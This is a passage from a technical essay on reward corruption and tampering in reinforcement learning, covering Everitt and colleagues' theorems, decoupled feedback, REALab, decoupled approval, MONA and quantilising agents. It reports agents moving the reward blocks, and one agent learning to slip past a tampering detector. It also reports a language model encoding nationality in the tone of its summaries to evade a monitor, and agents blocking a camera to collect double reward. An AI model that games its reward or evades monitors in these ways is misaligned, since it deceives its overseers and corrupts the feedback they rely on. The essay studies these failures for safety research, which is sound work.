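For the observed-reward agent, Everitt and colleagues also require that exactly one state has an observed reward of 1. The agent settles in that state whatever its prior. The class contains an environment with the same observed rewards in which that state has a true reward of $1/n$ and a state with an observed reward of $1/n$ has a true reward of 1. In that environment, the agent loses $1 - 1/n$ per step.

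The true-reward agent may not favour the highest reading, because its prior might make a reading of 1 suspicious. Let $s^*$ be the state that it thinks best after seeing every reading. The proof then finds an environment with the same readings in which $s^*$ is the worst choice:

- If $s^*$ has the lowest reading, let every reading be honest. Then $s^*$ deserves $1/n$ and the state that reads 1 deserves 1.
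- If $s^*$ has any other reading, let its true reward be $1/n$, and let some state with the lowest reading deserve 1. All the other readings are honest.

Suppose a wary agent in the six-state example prefers state 5. In the environment built against it, the true rewards of states 1 to 6 are 1, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6, 1/6 and 1. Only two of the observed rewards are false, and high rewards are still common enough. The agent observes the same rewards as in the environment where every observed reward is true, so it goes to state 5 and earns 1/6.

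The proof uses the agent's beliefs only to identify $s^*$. It would also apply to an agent with no beliefs that followed a fixed rule, such as always choosing the third-highest reading. Each of the six states has a true reward of only 1/6 in at least one possible environment, so any agent that predictably settles in one of them has a worst-case regret of 5/6. An agent can reduce this regret only by dividing its time between several states or choosing among them at random.

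The theorem concerns only some classes of environments. If the six-state agent knew that at most one reading was false, it could be certain that state 6's reading was true, because a false reading there would require a second one elsewhere. But the same limit would not protect the agent if the readings were 2/6, 3/6, 4/6, 5/6, 1 and 1, because either of the last two states might have a true reward of 1/6, and the agent might settle in that one.

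A limit on the number of corrupt states also doesn't show which states are corrupt. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* addresses this by assuming that the observed rewards of corrupt states differ sharply from those of nearby states. Its algorithm found the corrupt states in two simple grid environments and then learned the optimal policy. The six states have no such structure, because each is one step from every other and their true rewards are unrelated to their positions.

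### The condition on the prior

The result for the true-reward agent requires that, in at least one environment, some state looks strictly best once the agent has seen every reading. If $h$ is the agent's history at that point, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_b[\dot{R}(s^*) \mid h] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_b[\dot{R}(s) \mid h] \quad \text{for every other state } s$$

Nearly all priors satisfy this condition. A prior fails only if it produces an exact tie for first place in every environment, and a slight change to the probabilities would break such a tie. According to Everitt and colleagues, the priors that fail take up no volume in the space of all priors over a non-trivial class, just as a line takes up none of the area of a page. They add that some highly uniform priors may fail.

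Such priors aren't necessarily rare in practice, because a designer might choose a symmetrical prior on purpose. Even then, a tie doesn't protect an agent that always breaks it the same way, since the proof works whichever state the agent picks. In the conference version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to both agents, but the full proof requires it only for the true-reward agent.

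### Worst-case regret and expected reward

An obvious objection is that the theorem considers only an agent's worst-case regret. An agent in state 6 has the full regret of 5/6 in only one of the 171 possible environments, the swapped one. It has no regret in 156 of them, and its average regret over all 171 is about 0.03 per step. Moving to state 5 would lower its expected true reward by about 0.16 per step.

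By definition, no policy has a higher expected true reward than the Bayesian agent's, under the agent's own beliefs. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that no other policy can do at least as well as the Bayesian agent in every environment and better in one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average reward, and the Bayesian agent already has the highest. A policy that gains reward in some environments must therefore lose at least as much in others, after weighting by probability. The proof is about the reward an agent receives, but it uses only the weighted average, so it also works for true reward.

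If the true-reward agent's beliefs were well founded, it is therefore fair to defend it by saying that it did the best it could. To see how much depends on those beliefs, suppose that the honest and swapped environments are the only possibilities. We can then ignore states 2, 3 and 4, because state 5 is better than all of them in both environments.

| State | True reward, honest | True reward, swapped | Expected value if honest is 95% likely | Expected value if honest is 60% likely |
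|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

The agent chooses state 6 if it is more than 80% sure that the readings are honest. Suppose a manufacturer knows that its sensors swap rewards in this way in 5% of robots. Robots with that prior would choose state 6 and average 0.96 per step, while more cautious robots in state 5 would average 0.83. The true-reward agent works as intended in this case, even though one robot in twenty gets the lowest reward available. If the real rate is 60% and the designer set the prior to 5%, the average falls to 0.50, and the robots' experience never corrects the mistake.

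Experience cannot correct the agent's prior in this example, which matters because Bayesian agents can do very badly with poor priors even when every reward is genuine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that for any computable policy there is a prior under which Hutter's AIXI agent sticks to that policy, as long as its expected future reward does not fall too close to zero. AIXI keeps the bias because it explores too little. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses agents that explore without end and so learn to act optimally in every environment of a class. Endless exploration would be safe in the six-state example, which has no traps, but it would not help, because each state shows the same reading on every visit.

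There is also reason to think the worst case is more likely than one in 171. In the shower and in the boat race, the false reward was in the place the agent preferred. Everitt and colleagues observe that this would be very unlikely if corrupt states were scattered at random. A prior that gives all 171 possibilities equal probability does not account for this pattern.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) connects the two standards by applying von Neumann's minimax theorem to regret. For a finite set of environments, the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve equals the average regret of the best policy under the least favourable prior. With only the honest and swapped environments, any prior that makes the honest one between 20% and 80% likely is least favourable. Under such a prior, the true-reward agent can do no better than state 5,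 where it loses 1/6 in either environment, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

With all 171 possibilities, the best guarantee requires a mixture of states. An agent that settles in any single state risks losing 5/6, while one that divides its time equally between states 5 and 6 never loses more than 1/2. The least favourable prior must give every state in the best mixture the same expected true reward. The true-reward agent then has no reason to mix them in the right proportions, so a designer who chooses this prior may not get the best guarantee.

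*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues for using the worst-case standard in training. It is concerned with agents that learn a proxy goal, which leads to much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in a few. An agent trained for high average reward can pursue the proxy while losing little reward, because the situations that would expose it are rare. Training that concentrates on the situations where the agent's regret is highest gives those rare situations more weight. But calculating regret requires knowing the true reward, and in the six-state example nobody can tell the agent what it is.

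### Why the best average can still mean a permanent loss

It may still seem odd that an optimal learner never stops losing. Bayesian agents often do learn well enough for their regret per step to approach zero, and Hutter identified when this happens. Take any other policy $\pi$ and any environment $\mu$ in the class. Then

$$b(\mu)\,\text{Regret}(\pi^{\text{true}}, \mu) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} b(\nu)\,\text{Regret}(\pi^{\text{true}}, \nu) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} b(\nu)\,\text{Regret}(\pi, \nu)$$

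The first step holds because regret is never negative, so one term cannot exceed the whole sum. The second holds because the true-reward agent has the lowest average regret under its own beliefs. If the regret per step of $\pi$ approaches zero in every environment, the right-hand side divided by $t$ approaches zero, and so does the true-reward agent's regret per step in $\mu$. A Bayesian agent therefore learns to do well in every environment if some policy can.

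In the six-state example, no policy does well in both the honest and swapped environments. Any policy spends the same fraction of its time in each state in both environments, because it observes the same rewards in both. Each step in state 5 adds 1/6 to the regret in either environment, for a total of 1/3. A step in state 1 or state 6 adds nothing in one environment and 5/6 in the other. A step in any other state adds more than 1/3 in total. The two regrets per step therefore add up to at least 1/3 in the long run, and one of them must be at least 1/6. Hutter's result therefore does not rule out high regret for the true-reward agent in one of the two environments. The agent's average regret can be low even if it loses 5/6 per step in the swapped environment, because that loss adds only 0.005 to the average over the 171 possibilities.

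Adding a single possible environment can mean that no good policy exists. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) gives an example with two actions and a signal that is always the same. If the first action always gives a reward of 1 and the second 0, the learner needs no feedback and has no regret. If the first action's reward might instead be below 0, every learner's regret grows linearly with time in at least one of the two environments.

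In a monitored MDP, the agent cannot always see its reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a problem solvable if one policy is optimal for all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart, and unsolvable otherwise. An unsolvable problem is hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of those functions. The six-state problem is unsolvable and close to hopeless, since each state is the only best choice in at least one of the 171 possibilities. It is not hopeless, because a policy that rotates among states 1, 2 and 3 could be optimal only if three readings were false, and at most two can be.

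For unsolvable problems, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes a cautious rule: the agent assumes that every reward it can never observe has the lowest possible value, and acts optimally on that assumption. This requires the agent to know which rewards are missing, as it does in a monitored MDP. In the six-state example, the agent observes a reward in every state, so it does not know which ones to replace. If it assumes the worst about each state in turn, all six have a value of 1/6, and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them.

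### Two reasons for the same choice

The theorem gives both agents the same regret, but they go to state 6 for different reasons. Suppose a technician, whom both agents have good reason to trust, tells them that the observed reward in state 6 is false. The observed-reward agent stays, since it will still observe 1 there. The true-reward agent can now rule out all but 15 of the 171 possibilities. In each of these, one of the other five states has a true reward of 1, and the observed rewards in the remaining four are correct. State 5 now has the highest expected true reward, about 0.84, so the agent moves there. Its true reward there is at least 5/6, so its regret is at most 1/6 per step.

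Better information would correct the true-reward agent's behaviour, but the observed-reward agent would need a different objective. Everitt and colleagues conclude that treating the reward signal as evidence is "no magic bullet", because the agent does not know exactly how the signal relates to the true reward. They point out that a designer who knew this relation could simply write down a correct reward function. The technician's report helps because it comes from outside state 6. Everitt and colleagues also prove that with enough feedback of this kind, the true-reward agent's regret per step falls to zero.

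## Rewards that can be checked from more than one place

In the six-state example, the true-reward agent could learn about state 6 only by going there and getting the same reading again. Everitt and colleagues call such a state self-observing. In ordinary reinforcement learning every state is self-observing, so the agent never gets evidence against an inflated reading. The true-reward agent does much better if it can learn about a state from somewhere else. For example, the house robot could stand in the kitchen and ask a person whether showering was really worth a reward of 1.

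### Decoupled feedback

Everitt and colleagues call this arrangement decoupled feedback. At each step, an agent in state $s$ receives the name of a randomly chosen state $s'$ and a reward reading for it, $\hat{R}_s(s')$. If the agent can learn nothing about $s'$ from $s$, the reading is blank. In later work on reward tampering, they describe this as feedback on hypotheticals, since the agent learns the reward of a situation it is not in.

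An observation graph has a dot for each state, and an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ whenever an agent in $s$ can get a reading of the reward in $s'$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each dot has a single arrow that loops back to itself. With decoupled feedback there are also arrows between dots, and a dot with five incoming arrows is a state whose reward the agent can read from five states.

The assumption of limited corruption changes slightly, so that a state now counts as corrupt if any reading the agent takes there is false, whichever state the reading is about. Some states are safe, and at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. This definition suits sensor faults, because they depend on where the robot is. A short circuit in the shower may garble everything the robot hears there without affecting what it hears in the kitchen.

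### Two states and one possible fault

Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, in which every reward is 0 or 1 and at most one state is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the agent gets readings for both states in each of them. Suppose that in both places the readings are 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. With ordinary feedback, the agent would get only the 0 while in state 1 and only the 1 while in state 2. There are four possible true reward functions, and each implies that certain states are corrupt:

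| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states, given decoupled feedback | Corrupt states, given ordinary feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | None | None |
| 0 and 0 | Both | State 2 |
| 1 and 1 | Both | State 1 |
| 1 and 0 | Both | Both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, the agent can rule out every entry marked "both". This leaves one possible true reward function with decoupled feedback and three with ordinary feedback.

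The agent was lucky that the readings agreed. Suppose its readings in state 2 had been 1 for both states. One of the two states must then be corrupt, but it could be either, so the true reward of state 1 could be 0 or 1. A third place to take readings would let the agent determine which.

### How many places are enough

Everitt and colleagues prove a general condition for learning the true reward. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, and suppose that for every state $s'$ at least one of the following holds:

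- The agent can get a reading for $s'$ in some safe state.
- The agent can get readings for $s'$ in more than $2q$ different states.

Then some exploration policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps.

A reading from a safe state is true by assumption. If there is no such reading, the agent can take a majority vote over $2q+1$ places. At most $q$ of them give a false reading, so at least $q+1$ give the true one. With only $2q$ places the vote could tie, as it did between the two states whose readings disagreed.

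If at most two of the six risky states are corrupt, readings from five of them are enough to identify a state's true reward by majority. In the swapped environment, state 6 has a true reward of 1/6, state 1 has a true reward of 1, and only these two states are corrupt. If the agent gets readings for every state in every state, the other four states all give 1/6 for state 6 and 1 for state 1, so at least four of the six readings for each are correct. The true-reward agent then moves to state 1 and earns 1 per step, whereas with ordinary feedback it stayed in state 6 and earned 1/6.

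The proof uses an agent that wanders at random until it has taken every available reading in every state. It bounds the expected time by

$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$$

where $D$ is the longest expected journey between two states by the best route. For the six states the bound is 31,104 steps, although a random wanderer would in fact need only about 150 on average. In an environment where some states are far apart, the exponent makes the bound enormous. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent can learn the true reward, but not that it can do so quickly.

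An agent sometimes needs fewer readings. Once it has identified $q$ corrupt states, it knows that all the others are sound, and a single reading from any of them is enough. Everitt and colleagues mention a weaker condition based on this idea, in which the agent works out which states are corrupt and then ignores them.

### Why the true-reward agent's regret disappears

Under the same conditions, the true-reward agent's regret per step falls to zero:

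$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t} \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \text{Regret}(\pi^{\text{true}}, \mu) = 0$$

To prove this, Everitt and colleagues construct a different policy that does well in every environment. It explores until its observations determine the true reward function, then switches to UCRL2, a standard algorithm for learning to act in an ordinary MDP whose transitions are unknown. Exploration adds a fixed amount to the expected regret. After the switch, regret grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{t}$ unless UCRL2 fails. The probability of failure is at most $1/\sqrt{t}$, and a failure adds at most $t$ to the regret, so this possibility adds at most $\sqrt{t}$ to the expected regret. Divided by $t$, all three terms approach zero. By the inequality used for the six states, the true-reward agent's regret per step must then approach zero too.

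The result holds for any prior that gives every environment in the class some probability. So if a designer badly underestimates how often sensors swap rewards, the robot will make mistakes at first and then recover. With ordinary feedback, the robot could never correct the same error in its prior.

### The observed-reward agent with the same knowledge

Everitt and colleagues do not analyse the observed-reward agent under decoupled feedback, so its behaviour must be inferred from its objective. If its reward is still the reading for the state it occupies, it stays in state 6 of the swapped environment, as it did after the technician's report, and keeps losing 5/6 per step.

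One could also count every reading as reward, including readings about other states. The agent would then look for the place where its readings are highest on average. It would do best in a room where a fault turned every reading into 1.

### Supervisors, stories and careful evaluation

Everitt and colleagues apply their conditions to several ways of teaching an agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's reward can be read from only one place. The conditions require more than $2q$ places, so they hold only if $q$ is zero, which means the designer has ruled out all corruption.

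A form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a supervisor occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation, does much better. If the robot can hear these evaluations in the laboratory, and the laboratory is safe, one visit is enough to learn the reward of any situation the supervisor evaluates there.

Stories can also meet the conditions. News reports, novels and films describe events and convey what people think of them, and a robot in almost any room could hear a story about showers. An agent might still find a place where its story channel is faulty and carries only stories about the agent's greatness, but the stories it heard elsewhere would outweigh them.

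Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers the reward from a human's actions, is less reliable. A person who walks from the hall to the kitchen instead of the shower gives the agent evidence that the kitchen is at least as good as the shower, but no evidence about a distant attic. Each action is informative mainly about states a few steps away, so the agent may have too few places from which to learn about any given state.

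Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluation can overcome sensory corruption under reasonably realistic assumptions, but that ordinary rewards and observed human actions probably cannot overcome it completely. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

The case for stories depends on the readings being wrong in only a few places. If the robot reads the same misleading book in ten rooms, the majority vote counts ten matching readings as separate votes. Adding rooms helps only when the likely fault is in the rooms rather than in the book.

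### A human whose action the agent misreads

AI safety researchers had disagreed in informal discussions at conferences about whether an agent trained by cooperative inverse reinforcement learning could be misled by corrupt rewards. Some argued that it could not, because it uses its observations only as evidence about a true signal and has no incentive to corrupt that evidence. Others replied that the agent observes only the human's actions, which are a function of the reward, and is therefore just as vulnerable as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

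Everitt and colleagues answered with an example. The agent and the human share an environment with two states. The agent can go straight to either state, or it can stand back and let the human's action influence where they go. Whenever it stands back in state 2, it sees the human take the action that favours state 2, and half the time they end up in state 1 anyway. Two explanations fit:

- The human prefers state 2, and the agent sees the action correctly. The action succeeds in keeping them there only half the time.
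- The human prefers state 1 and is trying to get there, which works half the time. State 2 is corrupt, so the agent always mistakes this action for the other one.

Both explanations predict the same observations in state 2. State 1 provides no evidence for either, because the human cannot influence the move from there to state 2. If the agent considers corruption less likely than accurate perception, it concludes that the human prefers state 2 and stays there forever. If the human prefers state 1, the agent then has the highest possible regret.

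The example fails the conditions of the theorem because the agent can learn about the human's preference only in state 2, which is corrupt. It shows that an agent with no incentive to deceive itself is still not immune, but it does not show that such an agent is as vulnerable as an ordinary one. An ordinary agent can fail because of one stuck sensor, whereas this example also needs a carefully chosen set of transition probabilities. Everitt and colleagues accept that agents of this kind may be less vulnerable for that reason.

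### Errors shared by every reading

Checking a state's reward from more places does not help if the feedback is wrong in the same way in all of them. If the robot reads $1 - r$ from every place for a state whose true reward is $r$, all of its readings agree. The No Free Lunch argument therefore applies to decoupled feedback too, unless the designer can justify some limit on corruption.

A more ordinary case is a supervisor who sincerely but wrongly believes that a robot in the shower is doing useful work, and says so in the laboratory, the kitchen and the hall. All three states are then corrupt by the formal definition, so the assumption of limited corruption is false. A robot that relies on the assumption will still become certain that it should shower. Everitt and colleagues say that such errors of judgement, and irrational behaviour by a human the agent is watching, probably need different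 assumptions from sensor faults.

### REALab

The theorems concern agents that can explore every state and perform exact Bayesian calculations. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to test agents that learn with neural networks. Standard simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot tamper with. In REALab, a three-dimensional simulated world built at DeepMind, the reward is stored in objects that the agent can push, carry and throw.

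One such object consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis represents the current reward. At each step, the simulator moves one block to record the new reward, and the agent then reads the distance. If the agent pushes that block, it changes only one reading, but if it moves the other block, which is the reference point, every later reading will be wrong.

The formal model behind REALab, the corrupt feedback MDP, extends the CRMDP. At each step the agent may submit a query, for example about an action it has not taken, and receives an answer that may have been corrupted on the way. The model separates the true reward, which the researchers use to score the agent, from the feedback they choose for training it.

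In the main task, called Unlock Door, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. The best plan is to collect the small apples first. Kumar and colleagues described how agents with three kinds of feedback behaved:

- An agent trained on ordinary rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off.
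- An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone.
- An agent trained on advice about the long-term value of each action collected apples until it came close to a block, and then picked the block up.

The difference between the stored value and the value the agent reads directly measures corruption. It does not show whether the agent was tampering or had merely bumped into a block, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

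### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses REALab to test a training method based on decoupled feedback. The feedback is approval, a score for how good an action would be in the current state, counting its long-term consequences. Because the score already includes those consequences, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest approval at each step.

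In ordinary approval training, the agent takes an action and receives approval for that same action. If the action tampers with the feedback, it raises its own score. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from the answer. Everitt and colleagues' model gives feedback on a random state, whereas decoupled approval gives feedback on the current state and a hypothetical action.

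In an invented example, baking deserves approval of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever feedback the robot receives on that step. The robot currently presses the button 10% of the time. Under ordinary approval training, it observes 10 for pressing and 1 for baking, so it learns to press. Under decoupled approval, the button adds an average of 1 to the feedback, whichever action the robot asks about. The robot observes an average of 1 when it asks about pressing and 2 when it asks about baking, so it learns to bake. The gap stays at 1 however often the robot presses the button.

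The general argument has the same form. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the true approval of action $k$ in state $s$, and $c$ is the amount that corruption adds, then

$$\text{average feedback on } k = \delta(s,k) + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

The last term is the same for every $k$ because the agent chose its real action independently of its question, so the term cannot affect which action looks best. Uesato and colleagues prove that a version based on Q-learning converges to the policy with the highest approval. They also prove that a version based on policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each action directly, has the same average update as it would without corruption.

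Their agents have no beliefs about corruption. They maximise the feedback they observe, like the observed-reward agent, but they end up choosing the action with the highest true approval because the false part of the feedback does not depend on the action being evaluated. Uesato and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods that infer a hidden reward, which need accurate estimates of uncertainty. Such estimates are hard to get from neural networks.

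They trained each agent on Unlock Door and counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
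| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so 6% is a reasonable estimate of accidental disturbance. Most of the improvement came from approval alone, which removes the incentive to seek out the blocks. An agent trained with approval alone still tampered when its route to the apples passed close to the blocks. Decoupling reduced tampering by roughly a further 12 to 14 percentage points.

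The tampering detector was a neural network that lowered the agent's reward when it flagged possible tampering and ended the episode when it put the probability of tampering above 50%. It worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, ending 98% of that agent's episodes. But an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

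These results depend on favourable conditions. The approval came from a network trained with access to the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps, far more than a person could judge. A human would also have to imagine the consequences of actions that the agent never took. Most of the figures are averages over only two training runs.

The proofs also assume that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every question. A self-aggrandising action, which raises only its own score, breaks this assumption. Suppose the button adds 10 to the feedback only when the robot asks about pressing it. If the robot presses it 10% of the time, pressing and baking both get average feedback of 1. Below 10% the robot learns to bake, and above that it learns to press. Uesato and colleagues suspected that decoupled approval could still work if such actions were rare enough, but they did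 not prove it.

### Approval that does not wait for the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, took a related approach at Google DeepMind. The agent receives approval for the action it takes, but the overseer must judge the action by whether it seems likely to be useful, without seeing what it led to. At each step, the agent maximises only its immediate reward $r^I$ plus this approval $r^A$:

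$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} \left( r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right)$$

The agent therefore gains nothing by using one step to corrupt the reward for a later step. Farquhar and colleagues call such a plan multi-step reward hacking.

In the first test of MONA, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The first step earned reward for valid and correct tests, and the second for passing them. When ordinary reinforcement learning trained the model to maximise the total reward, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. MONA used the same rewards but trained each step only on that step's reward. The MONA model got less observed reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

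In the second test, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never detected this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

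Farquhar and colleagues then changed how the loan model's approval was calculated. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the result of its decision as the approval. The model being trained could no longer coordinate its summaries with its own later decisions, but it learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and its decisions depended on nationality again. The training was still short-sighted, but the hacking returned because the approval again depended on an outcome the model could influence.

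MONA does not prevent actions that are bad in themselves but look good to the overseer. In the programming test, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A MONA agent also still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. Because it learns only plans that an overseer can recognise as good, it may miss excellent ones that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought better monitoring was the first step for those systems.

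Their third test, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both in and collect twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the results the original team had released for neural-network agents. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

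The original work calculated approval exactly, from how useful each action would be to an agent that behaved as intended, but nobody could do this calculation for a realistic task. Heath replaced it with two learned classifiers, which estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to hacking. Approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, since his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The absence of hacking is therefore only weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has barely learned to push one box into the hole may not yet have learned to block the camera and push in two.

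## A grid with one false reward tile

Decoupled feedback lets the agent check a reward from a second place. Everitt and colleagues also looked for a method that works without this, and they tested it on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and the other tiles each have a reward of 0.1. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions or stay put, and it gets a reward of 0 if it walks into a wall. The grid never resets, so an agent that finds a good tile can stay there.

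They compared three kinds of agent:

- Q-learning with "epsilon-greedy" choice takes the action it values most 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.
- Softmax Q-learning takes every action with some probability, which is higher for actions it values more.
- The quantilising agent picks at random among the tiles whose observed reward reaches a threshold. They tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

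The figures below are average rewards per step over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Agent | Observed, one goal | True, one goal | Observed, two goals | True, two goals | Observed, four goals | True, four goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.671 | 0.074 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
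| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 | 0.931 | 0.621 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.944 | 0.504 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The two rewards differ only on the false tile, where they differ by exactly 1. Subtracting average true reward from average observed reward therefore gives the share of time an agent spent on that tile. With one goal tile, Q-learning spent about 91% of its time on the false tile and softmax about 64%. Extra goal tiles made no real difference to Q-learning, because a goal tile gives an observed reward of 0.9 and the false tile gives 1.

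Q-learning behaves here much as the observed-reward agent would, apart from its random moves. The experiment includes no counterpart to the true-reward agent. Everitt and colleagues ran neither of their two Bayesian agents on the grid, although the software they used, Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, can run Bayesian agents.

The true-reward agent's behaviour would have depended on its prior. Suppose it trusts the goal tiles' readings and thinks the true reward of the tile that reads 1 is either 1 or 0. It then settles on a goal tile if it thinks the reading of 1 has more than a 10% chance of being false. But if it is equally suspicious of every high reading, it discounts the goal tiles too, and the false tile still looks best.

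### The quantilising agent's regret

The quantilising agent, which Everitt and colleagues adapted from work by Jessica Taylor, has no beliefs about corruption. It wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state, with equal probability, from the set

$$S^\delta = \{ s : \hat{R}(s) \ge \delta \}$$

and stays there. Its regret bound uses the same assumptions as the six-state example. At most $q$ of the $n$ states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay in it, and high rewards are common.

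Every state in $S^\delta$ has an observed reward of at least $\delta$. At most $q$ of these states are corrupt, and at worst their true reward is 0. The agent therefore has a probability of at least $1 - q/|S^\delta|$ of choosing a state with a true reward of at least $\delta$. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so in the long run

$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; 1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{|S^\delta|}\right)$$

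Because high rewards are common, $S^\delta$ should contain at least $(1-\delta)n$ states. (It may contain slightly fewer if some corrupt states have low readings and high true rewards. The final bound still holds, because a corrupt state that hides a high reward cannot also fake one.) Substituting this number gives

$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; 1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)n}\right)$$

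A lower threshold admits more honest states, which makes a corrupt choice less likely, but it also admits states with lower rewards. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/n}$, which gives

$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; 1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06 per step. Both Bayesian agents can have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions. With two corrupt states out of six, the bound on regret is about 0.82, only slightly below the Bayesian agents' 5/6.

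However, the bound is pessimistic for the six states. The threshold there is 0.42, so the agent picks among states 3, 4, 5 and 6. Of the 171 possible environments, the worst for this agent is the one that swaps the true rewards of states 1 and 6. The four states then have an average true reward of 0.54, so the agent's expected regret is 0.46.

When the readings are accurate, this protection lowers the agent's average reward to 0.75 per step, while both Bayesian agents earn 1. Across all 171 environments, the agent averages about 0.76 and the Bayesian agents about 0.97. A designer who trusts the belief distribution should therefore prefer the true-reward agent.

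The bound also describes an average over the agent's random choice. In any single run, the agent may pick a corrupt state and stay there permanently.

### Where the randomness has to go

Choosing at random among high readings helps because false rewards tend to be where a maximising agent goes. It would not help if corrupt states were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues compare this with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but very slow on a few orderings. Shuffling the list first makes a bad ordering unlikely, even if an opponent chose the original list. Similarly, an opponent who can place one false reading knows where a maximising agent will settle, but can only guess where a quantilising agent will.

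Softmax and epsilon-greedy agents also randomise, but over actions, whereas a quantilising agent randomises over states. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With 100 actions, a random action leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time. Softmax does no better, since it gives each of those 99 actions at least as much probability as the honest one. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 1/2 chooses at random between the two states, so it picks the honest one half the time.

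Choosing at random among whole policies can fail in the same way, because a thousand high-scoring policies may all get their reward from one corrupt state. For environments where an agent cannot stay in one state and collect reward, Everitt and colleagues define a general quantilising agent. It groups states into sets that do not overlap, and each set must supply enough reward to support one policy. The agent picks a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy that state's set supports. A policy that gets its reward from many states is more likely to be chosen, and it would take many corrupt states to ruin it.

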